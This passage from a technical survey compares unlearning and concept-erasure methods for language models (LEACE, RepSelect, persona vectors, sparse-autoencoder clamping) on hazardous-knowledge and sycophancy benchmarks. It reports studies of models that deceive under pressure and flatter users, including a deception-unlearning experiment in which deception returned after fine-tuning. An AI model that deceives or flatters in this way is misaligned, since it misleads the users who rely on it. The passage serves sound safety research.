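On Zephyr-7B, eight steps lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1% on the WMDP biosecurity questions and from 44.7% to 27.7% on the cybersecurity ones. MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU reached about the same scores, but K-FADE changed the model less on ordinary requests. On 30,000 general instructions not used to estimate the curvature, the average divergence per token was 0.029 for K-FADE and 0.053 for RMU.

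The comparison selected directions used for biology in general, not just for dangerous pathogens. On the requests that changed most, K-FADE made the model write gibberish about cell biology, virology and genetics. McKinney and colleagues attribute this to a forget set made of virology papers. The retain set for the biology steps was also general Wikipedia text, in which these subjects are rare, so editing them appeared to do little damage. Low retain variance shows that the retain set makes little use of a direction, but other harmless text may still use it.

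Fine-tuning also weakened K-FADE's unlearning. McKinney and colleagues suggest saving the weight change K-FADE makes and adding it again after further training. This often worked better than doing the same with other methods' weight changes. A developer can do this, but it doesn't prevent someone else from weakening the unlearning by fine-tuning a downloaded copy.

### RepSelect with directions from the retain set

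Sondej and colleagues approximate the same formula without storing either covariance matrix. They sum the ordinary weight gradient over the retain set and compute the singular value decomposition of the sum. They then divide the forget update by the squared singular values along the top 512 directions on both sides.

The squares come from the way the summed gradient relates to the covariances. Write M for the retain gradient, the sum of g ⊗ a over retain tokens. Then

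MᵀM = Σₛ Σₜ (gₛ·gₜ) aₛ ⊗ aₜ

If output gradients for different tokens are nearly orthogonal, only the terms with s = t remain, leaving a weighted sum of a ⊗ a that is close to a multiple of R. The squared singular values of M are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, so they approximate the retain variances. The original soft collapse divided by the unsquared singular values, which corresponds to dividing by standard deviations.

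As in the original method, the 512th direction and all those below it keep their full size. RepSelect thus treats the remaining directions as if they had the same retain variance as the 512th. This floor on the variances prevents a poorly measured direction with almost no retain variance from dominating the update.

The ablation compares this variant with the squared collapse based on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues left out the elicitation step so that it would not affect the comparison. Directions from the retain set did better on RWKU with all three models, including an improvement from 37.5% to 23.8% with Qwen3.5-9B. They also did better for both tendencies, but the source of the directions made little difference on the WMDP facts.

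Taking the directions from the retain set without also squaring the singular values did not improve results. With the original collapse, directions from the forget set tended to do better, although this depended on the dataset. Based on the derivation, this may be because dividing by standard deviations corrects for only part of the retain damage. The squared, two-sided version based on the retain set was the best or close to the best in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

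This pattern fits the common-feature problem, since the retain set helps where the forget texts share much of what the model should lose. The retain sets for tendencies are also unusually informative. The one for sycophancy pairs the forget set's prompts with impartial answers, so the two sets differ mainly in the flattery. But for animal abuse, Sondej and colleagues also tried BeaverTails' own safe exchanges as the retain set, and these worked about as well as their closely matched retain set.

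The ablation is good evidence that the retain set is the better source for tendencies, but the reductions that were 4 to 40 times as large as the best baseline's come from the older version.

### When the forget set shares something worth keeping

Sometimes the feature that the forget examples share is the one to protect. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* has a model forget individuals who mostly belong to one demographic group, without changing its assumptions about the rest of the group. Its method, FAUN, applies PCA to activations from the whole training set. It then subtracts the overall mean from the average forget activation and ranks the components by how strongly the result lies along them, ignoring their variances. FAUN drops the highest-ranked components, on the assumption that they contain information about the group, and builds the unlearning step from the others.

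In the test on men with right-wing political views, the paper measured how much the model's predictions about unfamiliar people depended on a protected attribute such as gender, with zero meaning no dependence. This dependence was 23.3 without PCA, 18.3 with ordinary PCA and 0.2 with the informed selection. Accuracy on the forgotten people was 31.4%, 38.7% and 34.8% respectively, so the model was fairer with the informed selection but forgot slightly less than it did without PCA.

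If we used this rule to unlearn flattery from a forget set in which every text flatters, it would drop the components that contain the flattery. The forget examples share the group in one case and the target in the other, and we can't tell which from the activations alone, so someone has to decide in advance.

### When harmless text has the harmful feature too

Comparing variances works only if the harmful feature is rarer in the retain set. In the earlier example, the forget variances were 6.25 for the grammar, 4 for the tendency and 0.2 for a single fact. Suppose the retain set contains the grammar equally often, never contains the fact, and contains the tendency in a share q of its tokens. With ε = 0.1, the ratios are:

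| Share q | Grammar | Tendency | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 |

The tendency stands out when the retain set is free of it. Once it appears in about 14% of retain tokens, the fact stands out more, and at 50% the comparison can't distinguish the tendency from grammar. Web text and chat logs contain plenty of flattery, so an unchecked retain set could easily have this problem.

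The methods handle such overlap differently. Zhou and colleagues show that their projection still allows forgetting unless the forget gradient lies entirely in the space of the retain gradients. But if the part of the forget gradient related to the tendency lies in that space, what remains after projection may have little to do with the tendency. Gauss-Newton steps and the new RepSelect variant penalize changes along the shared direction but still allow small ones.

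Forget and retain variance may also be hard to separate in the original model, even when the two sets differ in content. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that had to forget whole classes. In the original classifier, the top principal components of the retain features described the forget features about as well as the retain features. A clear difference appeared only in a classifier retrained without the forgotten classes, and it was smaller when the forgotten examples came from classes also in the retain set. The paper's method therefore learns a projection that keeps retain variance and removes forget variance, instead of relying on the existing components.

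Choosing the retain set carefully can reduce the overlap, but some features are necessarily active in both sets. Suppose a direction represents how far an answer agrees with the user, with flattering answers at +2 and blunt ones at −2. If the forget set contains only flattering answers and the retain set only blunt ones, the average squared value along the direction is 4 in both. Every criterion based on variances or average squares then treats the direction as fully shared, although the sign of the values separates the two sets perfectly.

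## Choosing directions from labelled examples

Supervised methods choose directions using labels that record whether each example shows the concept. For example, if we label each flattering answer 1 and each blunt answer 0, the two groups average +2 and −2 along the agreement direction. These averages depend on the sign of the values, which a variance does not capture. A forget set and a retain set can serve as the two groups if they differ in little besides the concept.

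### Three directions from the same labels

The simplest choice is the difference in means:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept, and μ₀ is the mean of those without it. The difference in means works in the case where ranking by variance fails, because a feature that is equally common in both groups cancels out, however large its variance, while a feature present in every example of one group and absent from the other contributes its full strength.

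A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·a + b from an activation a and converts the result into a probability that the example shows the concept. Training fits w and b to the labels, usually by logistic regression, and w then serves as the direction to remove.

The linear discriminant corrects the difference in means for variation within the groups:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Σ is the covariance matrix of activations within each labelled group, averaged over the two groups. Its inverse turns w away from directions along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label. The direction w maximises the ratio of the squared distance between the group means to the variance within the groups, so it is a labelled version of the ratio criterion. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, a logistic probe trained on enough data finds the same direction.

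In the earlier example, the grammar lies along (1, 0) with a variance of 6.25, and the tendency lies along (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 4. Suppose all the flattering examples and no others have the tendency, and each entry has added noise of variance 1. Then Δμ is (2.4, 3.2), and the variance within each group is 7.25 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The discriminant is (2.4/7.25, 3.2/1) = (0.33, 3.2), which is nearly vertical. The accuracies below assume bell-shaped groups of equal size.

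| | Difference in means | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit direction | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.10, 0.99) |
| Distance between the means | 4 | 3.43 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Accuracy when classifying with this direction | 87% | 95% |
| Best linear accuracy after removing this direction | 50% | 65% |

The discriminant detects the tendency better because the grammar hardly affects the discriminant. But removing the discriminant leaves most of the tendency's horizontal part, which a new classifier can find. Removing the difference in means makes the two class means equal.

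The discriminant is more useful for filtering an update. The best update in the earlier derivation was S⁻¹GR⁻¹. If every forget token has the same output gradient g, the activation side of this update is R⁻¹μ₁. If the retain activations also average zero, this is the difference in means corrected by the retain covariance. The variant of RepSelect that takes its directions from the retain set therefore approximates a linear discriminant in this simple case.

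With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a constant λ to every variance, just as the ratio criterion adds ε. A large λ gives the difference in means, and a smaller one gives a direction closer to the discriminant.

The difference in means also tends to be more stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed each direction twice, from separate halves of the topics. For English text in one model, the agreement between the halves was 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for probes. In Yoruba, it was close to zero for both, so a method that works in one language can fail in another. The choice matters less when the groups are easy to separate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026),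 the cosine similarity between probe and mean-difference directions was at least 0.98 for compassion, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the groups overlapped more.

### Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses the problem shown by the 65% in the table. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from all the activations, and repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no probe does better than guessing. In our example, the second round would remove the only remaining dimension, along with the grammatical information.

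Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, show how wasteful this can be. They erased part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed only 17 dimensions, because 18 means can differ along at most 17 directions. It replaces each activation x with

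r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them to have the same variance in every direction and no correlations. P keeps only the whitened directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two groups, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·Δμ] Δμ

where w is the linear discriminant. LEACE thus uses the discriminant to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the difference in means. Suppose an activation differs from the mean by (5, 0) because of its grammar. Ordinary removal of the direction Δμ subtracts (1.8, 2.4), a vector of length 3. LEACE subtracts (0.36, 0.48), of length 0.6, because the discriminant hardly responds to grammar. *MidSteer* (2026) includes a proof that ordinary removal and LEACE are the same when the activations are already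 whitened and have a mean of zero.

LEACE relies on the theorem that no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same mean. Doing better means having a lower expected loss, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. A linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, and for a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. If the means are equal, the average output is the same for every group, so always guessing that output gives an expected loss at least as low as the classifier's. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy.

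Many functions make the means equal. Belrose and colleagues prove that among all affine functions (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that do this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. This holds even if changes along some directions count for more than others.

### Protecting what goes with the concept

Even a small change can damage important information that is correlated with the concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), makes the mean activations of the concept's classes equal and also keeps the covariance between the activations and a second label unchanged. If we labelled the grammar in our example, SPLINCE would leave (5, 0) unchanged and still remove (2.4, 3.2). It cannot do both when the two labels correlate with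 the same direction.

The extra requirement makes no difference if we retrain a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation. Holstege and colleagues prove that the classifier's predictions then depend only on which directions the eraser deletes, and these methods delete the same ones. The requirement can matter in a language model, where the later layers are not retrained after the edit.

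*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that making the means equal has a drawback whenever the concept is associated with a task. Suppose 80% of flattering answers and 20% of blunt ones are false, and a score is 1 for false answers and 0 for true ones. The score averages 0.8 for flattering answers and 0.2 for blunt ones, so erasing flattery means closing a gap of 0.6. If the eraser does this by lowering the score of every flattering answer by 0.6, a false answer scores 0.4 if it is flattering and 1 if it is blunt. The score is then less useful for finding false answers, and anyone who knows that an answer is false can tell from its score whether it is flattering.

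Their method, TC-LEACE, equalises the means separately among examples with the same task label. The overall means of the flattering and blunt groups may then still differ, but only because the groups have different rates of false answers. He and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, erasing information about whether a chest tube was present while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

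So before unlearning a concept, we must decide whether to remove the correlated information too. LEACE's stronger requirement may be appropriate if false answers are part of what makes flattery harmful, but TC-LEACE's is the better fit if the model needs to recognise false answers to correct them.

### What equal means leave open

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the value along some direction is 0 for blunt answers and either +3 or −3, equally often, for flattering ones. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the value separates the two groups perfectly. Language models contain non-linear layers that could compute something like a square. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information.

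The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, the means will differ slightly because of sampling error. He and colleagues estimate that the squared difference, measured after whitening, grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

Later layers can recompute a concept that has been erased at an earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase it at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. They used this procedure, called concept scrubbing, to remove part of speech from several language models. With LEACE as the eraser, the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Removing the differences in means without whitening raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting from token frequencies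 alone. On Pythia-6.9B, LEACE also did worse than token frequencies, raising the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 against a baseline of 2.66. Part of speech is a common feature on which much else depends, and erasing a tendency could do similar damage if other behaviour relies on it.

The theorem assumes that whatever reads the activations can adapt, but that the activations stay as the eraser left them. Relearning breaks the second assumption because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such erasure would learn to encode the concept non-linearly. A relearning test is therefore still needed even when the class means are equal.

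### Labelling a tendency

For a behavioural tendency, most of the effort goes into finding examples that differ only in that behaviour. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, built such a dataset from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Both versions of each dialogue contain the same question, the same correct answer from a model and the same reply from a user who doubts it. The model then retracts its answer in the sycophantic version and stands by it in the other.

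Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the versions from activations in different parts of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma, the best probe reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The best probe on an MLP module reached 97.3%. They then shifted the activations against each probe's direction and measured how often the model was right after the user objected:

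| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Prompt asking for truthful answers | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Probe directions in MLP modules | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Random directions in MLP modules | 45.1% | 42.0% |

Intervening worked best on attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the MLP modules, the probe directions did worse than random ones, even though the probes were highly accurate. This matters for filters such as CIR, which edit MLP weights, because a direction that reveals sycophancy there may not control it.

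Persona vectors use the difference in means to find a direction for a trait from a written description of it. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one instructing it to show the trait and the other to avoid it. The persona vector is the mean activation over the answers with the trait minus the mean over those without. The version in *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions for each trait. A second model scores the answers, and the method keeps only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) evaluated each vector on 20 other questions, which guards against a direction that fits only the original questions.

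Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They added increasing multiples of each vector to the activations while a judge scored the trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 at first and rose by at least 10 points, and natural if it already scored 70 or more and hardly rose. Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one that resisted steering. Gpt-oss had 18, 29 and 5, with one trait missing because the model would not write examples of it. Sycophancy was among the traits with the largest gains.

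These results show that a difference in means can capture a common behavioural feature without ranking directions by variance. But most of these experiments added the vector to produce flattery. Removing it might not prevent flattery, because a model might have several ways of flattering people, of which the vector activates only one.

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna used a contrastive forget set for deception to change the weights. Each entry contains one question in two contexts, one neutral and one that puts pressure on the model to deceive. A pair enters the set only if the model answers honestly in the neutral context and deceptively under pressure, so the set records deceptions that each model actually commits. For sycophancy, 18% of the 7,268 candidates passed this filter with one 32-billion-parameter model and 37% with another.

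Tang and Khanna did not extract directions, but their results show that such pairs differ in context as well as behaviour. Training the models to give their neutral answers under pressure removed some of the behaviour, but the models also began to ignore the context. They kept only 2 of 30 secrets that a prompt had asked them to keep, compared with 27 and 28 before training. Tang and Khanna corrected this by using the retain set described earlier and adding to the model's reasoning a sentence that acknowledged the pressure. Deception then fell from 50% to 2.5% in one model and from 67% to 1.0% in the other, and the models kept 25 and 28 secrets. After a short relearning test, deception rose to 79% and 59%, by a slightly different measure.

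A difference in means between the two contexts would have the same flaw, because it would include the model's representation of the pressure. Comparing honest and deceptive answers given under the same pressure would avoid this.

### When the pairs differ in something else

Any consistent difference between the two groups of examples becomes part of the direction. Suppose flattery raises the second entry of an activation by 4, and flattering answers also tend to be longer, which raises the first entry by 4. The difference in means is then (4, 4), halfway between flattery and length. Removing this direction from a flattering answer of ordinary length, (0, 4), leaves (−2, 2). Half of the flattery remains, and the model represents the answer as unusually short. Collecting more examples of the same kind makes the estimate of (4, 4) more precise but does not move it towards (0, 4). Differences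 that favour neither group average out, so pairs need to match on length, topic and style only on average.

Correcting for covariance doesn't solve this problem either. If length varies little within each group, the discriminant may give length even more weight than the difference in means does.

Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a confound of this sort in their forget set of 400 sycophantic answers that the models had written. Many answers opened with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right!", and the first few tokens dominated the unlearning update. A model could lower the loss by dropping the phrase while continuing to agree. The researchers therefore gave the first 15 tokens at most a tenth of the usual weight.

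On Llama-3-8B, the weighted method lowered agreement with the user's opinion on philosophy questions from 94.8% to 43.2%, although the forget set contained no philosophy. Random guessing would give 36.5%. The same method without the weights lowered agreement to 43.6%, so the stock phrases seem to have done little harm in that model. The weights made more difference on Qwen2.5-7B, where agreement was 83.7% with them and 87.9% without. Genadi and colleagues used sycophantic and steadfast dialogues that also have typical openings, such as an apology, which might account for some of their probes' accuracy.

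Persona vectors have a different confound, role-playing, because a prompt to show a trait is also a prompt to play a role. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares persona vectors with features from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that is trained on two models at once. A feature for theatrical prose was among the ten closest to each of the vectors for evil and hallucination. These traits have little in common, so the shared feature may well come from the role-playing. If so, erasing either vector would also affect fiction.

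### How the methods compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding directions for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and the supervised methods had 144 labelled examples for each concept. The detection score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For the steering score, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the activations, and a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

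| Source of the direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA was the worst of the five at detection, as expected, since it cannot distinguish the concept from other sources of variance. Using all the examples instead of only those with the concept made no significant difference. The probe matched the difference in means at detection but scored less than half as high at steering. A simple prompt scored 0.894, far higher than any of these directions. Sparse autoencoders may do better than their scores in the table, since *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much stronger steering from features chosen with labelled data.

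The benchmark is only indirect evidence about unlearning. Its concepts are mostly narrow, and counting words scored 0.914 at detecting them, almost as high as the best directions. The benchmark also tested whether a single PCA component could detect the concept, whereas CIR and RepSelect use many components to find what to protect.

PCA can miss the concept's direction even when the examples are paired. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the activations in each pair, centres the differences, and takes their first principal component. If the concept contributes the same vector to every difference, centring removes that vector, and the component then reflects how the pairs differ from one another. The mean of the uncentred differences would be the vector we want.

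In the newer comparison, Sadeghi and Becker explain why good probes can steer badly. They tested a series of directions between the discriminant and the difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They held side effects constant, measured as the divergence in predictions on ordinary text, so that no direction could steer better just by disrupting the model more. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detection, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best direction for probing had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. Across ten layers in each model, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

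For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to find the directions and to steer. The difference in means is therefore the safer default for changing a behaviour, and the discriminant is the safer default for detecting it. LEACE's formula uses both, the discriminant to detect the concept and the difference in means to change the representation.

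### When one direction is not enough

With two labels, the difference in means gives a single direction, even if the behaviour takes several forms. Suppose flattery about a user's writing shifts activations by (4, 0), and flattery about their politics shifts them by (0, 4). If the two are equally common, the difference in means is (2, 2). Removing this direction leaves shifts of (2, −2) and (−2, 2). These average to zero, so the theorem's condition holds for flattery as a whole. But each shift keeps 71% of its original length, and anyone who knows whether the subject is writing or politics can still detect the flattery.

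TC-LEACE deals with this by removing up to two directions for a single yes-or-no concept, one for each value of the task label. We could do the same for a tendency by labelling the subject of each example and removing the difference in means for every subject. In this example, removing both (4, 0) and (0, 4) would erase flattery completely, along with anything else in those two dimensions.

Several results suggest that real tendencies need more than one direction. In *Gotta Catch them all*, sycophancy largely remained after its principal directions were removed. In the crosscoder comparison, every persona vector had a cosine similarity below 0.4 with even its closest feature, and the vector for evil combined features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompts. A crosscoder can split one direction into several features, so this does not prove that the behaviour itself has several dimensions.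 The sycophancy probes of Genadi and colleagues also worked best when used to intervene on several attention heads, each with its own direction.

Estimating more directions requires more labelled data. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 20 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in every entry. With 100 examples in each group, the estimated direction has a typical cosine similarity of 0.91 with the true one. If we divide the same examples among ten subjects, each estimate uses only ten examples per group, and the similarity falls to 0.57.

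## Choosing features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text, which reduces the need for labels. The forget and retain sets are then needed only to choose which directions to suppress.

### How the autoencoder learns its directions

An SAE is a small network attached to one point in the language model. It turns an activation h into a list of feature activations a, and then rebuilds h from the list:

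a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is a feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. The matching column of W_dec is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training lowers

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any token.

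The penalty lets an SAE separate features that PCA mixes. In the earlier example, grammar lies along (1, 0) with strength 5 and the tendency lies along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 4, and each is independently present in half of the tokens. If the decoder directions match these two features, the activations add up to 4.5 per token on average. If they match the two principal components instead, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 5.2, because a token with only one feature still needs both components. The penalty is therefore lower when the decoder directions match the features.

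The matching encoder directions are (1, −0.75) for grammar and (0, 1.25) for the tendency. For a token with both features, h is (7.4, 3.2), and its dot products with these directions are 5 and 4. The dot product with the tendency's encoder direction doesn't depend on grammar, while the tendency's decoder direction is the one the tendency adds to h. LEACE also uses different directions to detect a concept and to remove it.

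An SAE can also be overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the activation has entries. Most of the studies below use open SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that have about 16,000 features for activations with 2,304 entries. ReLU makes this possible by letting two features share a dimension. In the earlier example, flattering answers are at +2 along a direction v and blunt ones are at −2. One feature can have the encoder direction v and another −v, so that the first is active only on flattery and the second only on bluntness. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU decoder can recover two such features almost perfectly if both are rare. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

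### Scoring and suppressing features

The usual selection procedure has five steps:

1. Run the forget and retain sets through the model and the SAE, and record each feature's activations.
2. Score each feature on both sets.
3. Discard features that are too active on the retain set.
4. Keep the K features with the highest forget scores.
5. Suppress these features while the model runs, or train the model to stop producing them.

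The simplest score is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Another is its mean squared activation, which also counts strength. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, justify squaring with a theorem. If a feature shifts the model's output in proportion to its activation, then setting it to zero changes the output distribution by an expected divergence of

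κᵢ E[aᵢ²]

where κᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to feature i. They divide the forget score by the retain score, which cancels κᵢ, and keep the features with the highest ratios. They then rank those by forget score alone. This second ranking compares different features, so κᵢ no longer cancels, and a very active feature with little effect on the output can rank high. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the two mean squares instead of dividing them.

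Suppression usually means clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. With a decoder direction dᵢ of length one, clamping feature i to −c changes the activation to

h′ = h − (aᵢ + c) dᵢ

Setting c to zero removes only the feature's own contribution, while projecting out dᵢ also removes what other features contribute along that direction. On a token where only grammar is present, projecting out the tendency's direction therefore still changes the activation, as before, but setting the tendency's feature to zero changes nothing because it is already inactive.

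### When the cut-off discards the harmful feature

The third step can fail on a common tendency. Here are four features, with a forget set of flattering answers and a retain set of ordinary chat:

| Feature | Strength | Share of forget tokens | Share of retain tokens | Forget mean square | Retain mean square | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Flattery | 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.32 | 25 |
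| Politics | 6 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 10 |
| A single fact | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |

A rule that discards every feature active on more than 1% of retain tokens excludes grammar from the candidates for suppression, as intended, but it also excludes flattery. With K = 2, we would suppress politics and the single fact, so the model would get worse at discussing politics and still flatter people. PCA-based filters protect a tendency because it is common in the forget set, whereas this rule protects flattery because it is too common in the retain set, even though it is 25 times as common in the forget set.

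Both the ratio and the difference of mean squares rank flattery first here, so the strict cut-off causes the failure. But either score can fail in other cases. Like the variance ratio, the ratio of mean squares misses flattery once flattery is common enough in the retain set. If flattery were active on 20% of retain tokens, the difference would still rank it first, with a score of 4.8. But if grammar were also active on 80% of forget tokens, the difference would select grammar instead, with a score of 7.5.

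### Clamping below zero

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used such a cut-off, with 1% as their example. They tested two small Gemma chat models on WMDP's biology questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which removes most lucky guesses.

The first experiment tested a single feature, active on text about natural selection and adaptation, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Clamping the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. With the clamp at around −20, the model gave a wrong answer the same confidence, with very little added loss on web text. The feature's highest recorded activation was about 11, so a clamp at −20 does more than erase the feature; it pushes the model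 well outside its usual range. The result therefore doesn't show that the feature contained the answer. Other features, or parts of the activation that the SAE fails to capture, may have supplied the answer when the clamp was at zero.

Clamping 10 to 50 features at once in Gemma-2-2B unlearned about as much as RMU. It reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the methods for intervening with them would have to improve.

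### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Later work tried to reduce the damage by clamping less often. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the activation level at which a clamp takes effect. In a second version, called Refusal Clamp, the selected biology features only act as a trigger. When one of them exceeds the threshold, the method clamps a different feature, associated with refusing requests, to a large negative value. These are the best settings for each method on Gemma-2-2B:

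| | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp with raised threshold | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp caused the most forgetting and the most damage. Its success also shows that a good trigger can be enough for unlearning, since the direction it pushes along has no particular connection with biology. The comparison with RMU somewhat favours the clamps, because Khoriaty and colleagues selected their features using harmless biology papers as the retain set but trained RMU with general Wikipedia text.

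Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), the method of Muhamed and colleagues, bases the decision on a whole text instead of a single token. It computes

ρ = share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active

and compares this with a threshold, typically the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set. Below the threshold, the model runs unchanged. Above it, DSG clamps all the selected features on every token. By construction, about 5% of retain texts exceed the threshold too.

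DSG lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B's chat version to 29.6% on biology questions that the model had originally answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. RMU lowered it to 50.0%, and the method of Farrell and colleagues lowered it to 59.2%. All three methods kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on selected MMLU questions, but these covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they are a weak test of damage to ordinary biology knowledge.

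A harder test used news articles, with forget and retain sets from the same source. DSG reduced the knowledge score on the forgotten articles from 29.5 to 0.4, but on the retained articles only from 26.8 to 25.7. It was less effective against word-for-word recall, which fell from 21.2 to 11.8.

DSG works more like a topic detector that disrupts the model's output when it detects the topic than like a way to find where knowledge is stored. The experiments do not compare it with a separate classifier that blocks the question, which might work as well. The design also suits knowledge better than tendencies, because a question about viruses reveals its topic immediately, while a request that leads to flattery may look like any other until the model starts to answer.

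### Writing the change into the weights

Clamps run alongside the model and don't change its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave the clamps out, which Khoriaty and colleagues call trivial. DSG can resist relearning, but only if the developer keeps control of the model and gives others no access beyond fine-tuning. When DSG was active during fine-tuning on the WMDP biology questions, accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes over the data before it recovered.

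SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning (SSPU) uses the features to guide training instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, build two subspaces from decoder directions, one from the features most active on the forget set and one from the least active. They then train much as in RMU, except that the random target vector must lie in the second subspace. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the first subspace, a penalty discourages weight changes δ outside it:

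‖(I − UUᵀ)δ‖²

SSPU steers the update towards directions that the forget set uses heavily, whereas CIR removes such directions from the update when they are common. SSPU relies on the comparison with the retain set to exclude features that both sets share.

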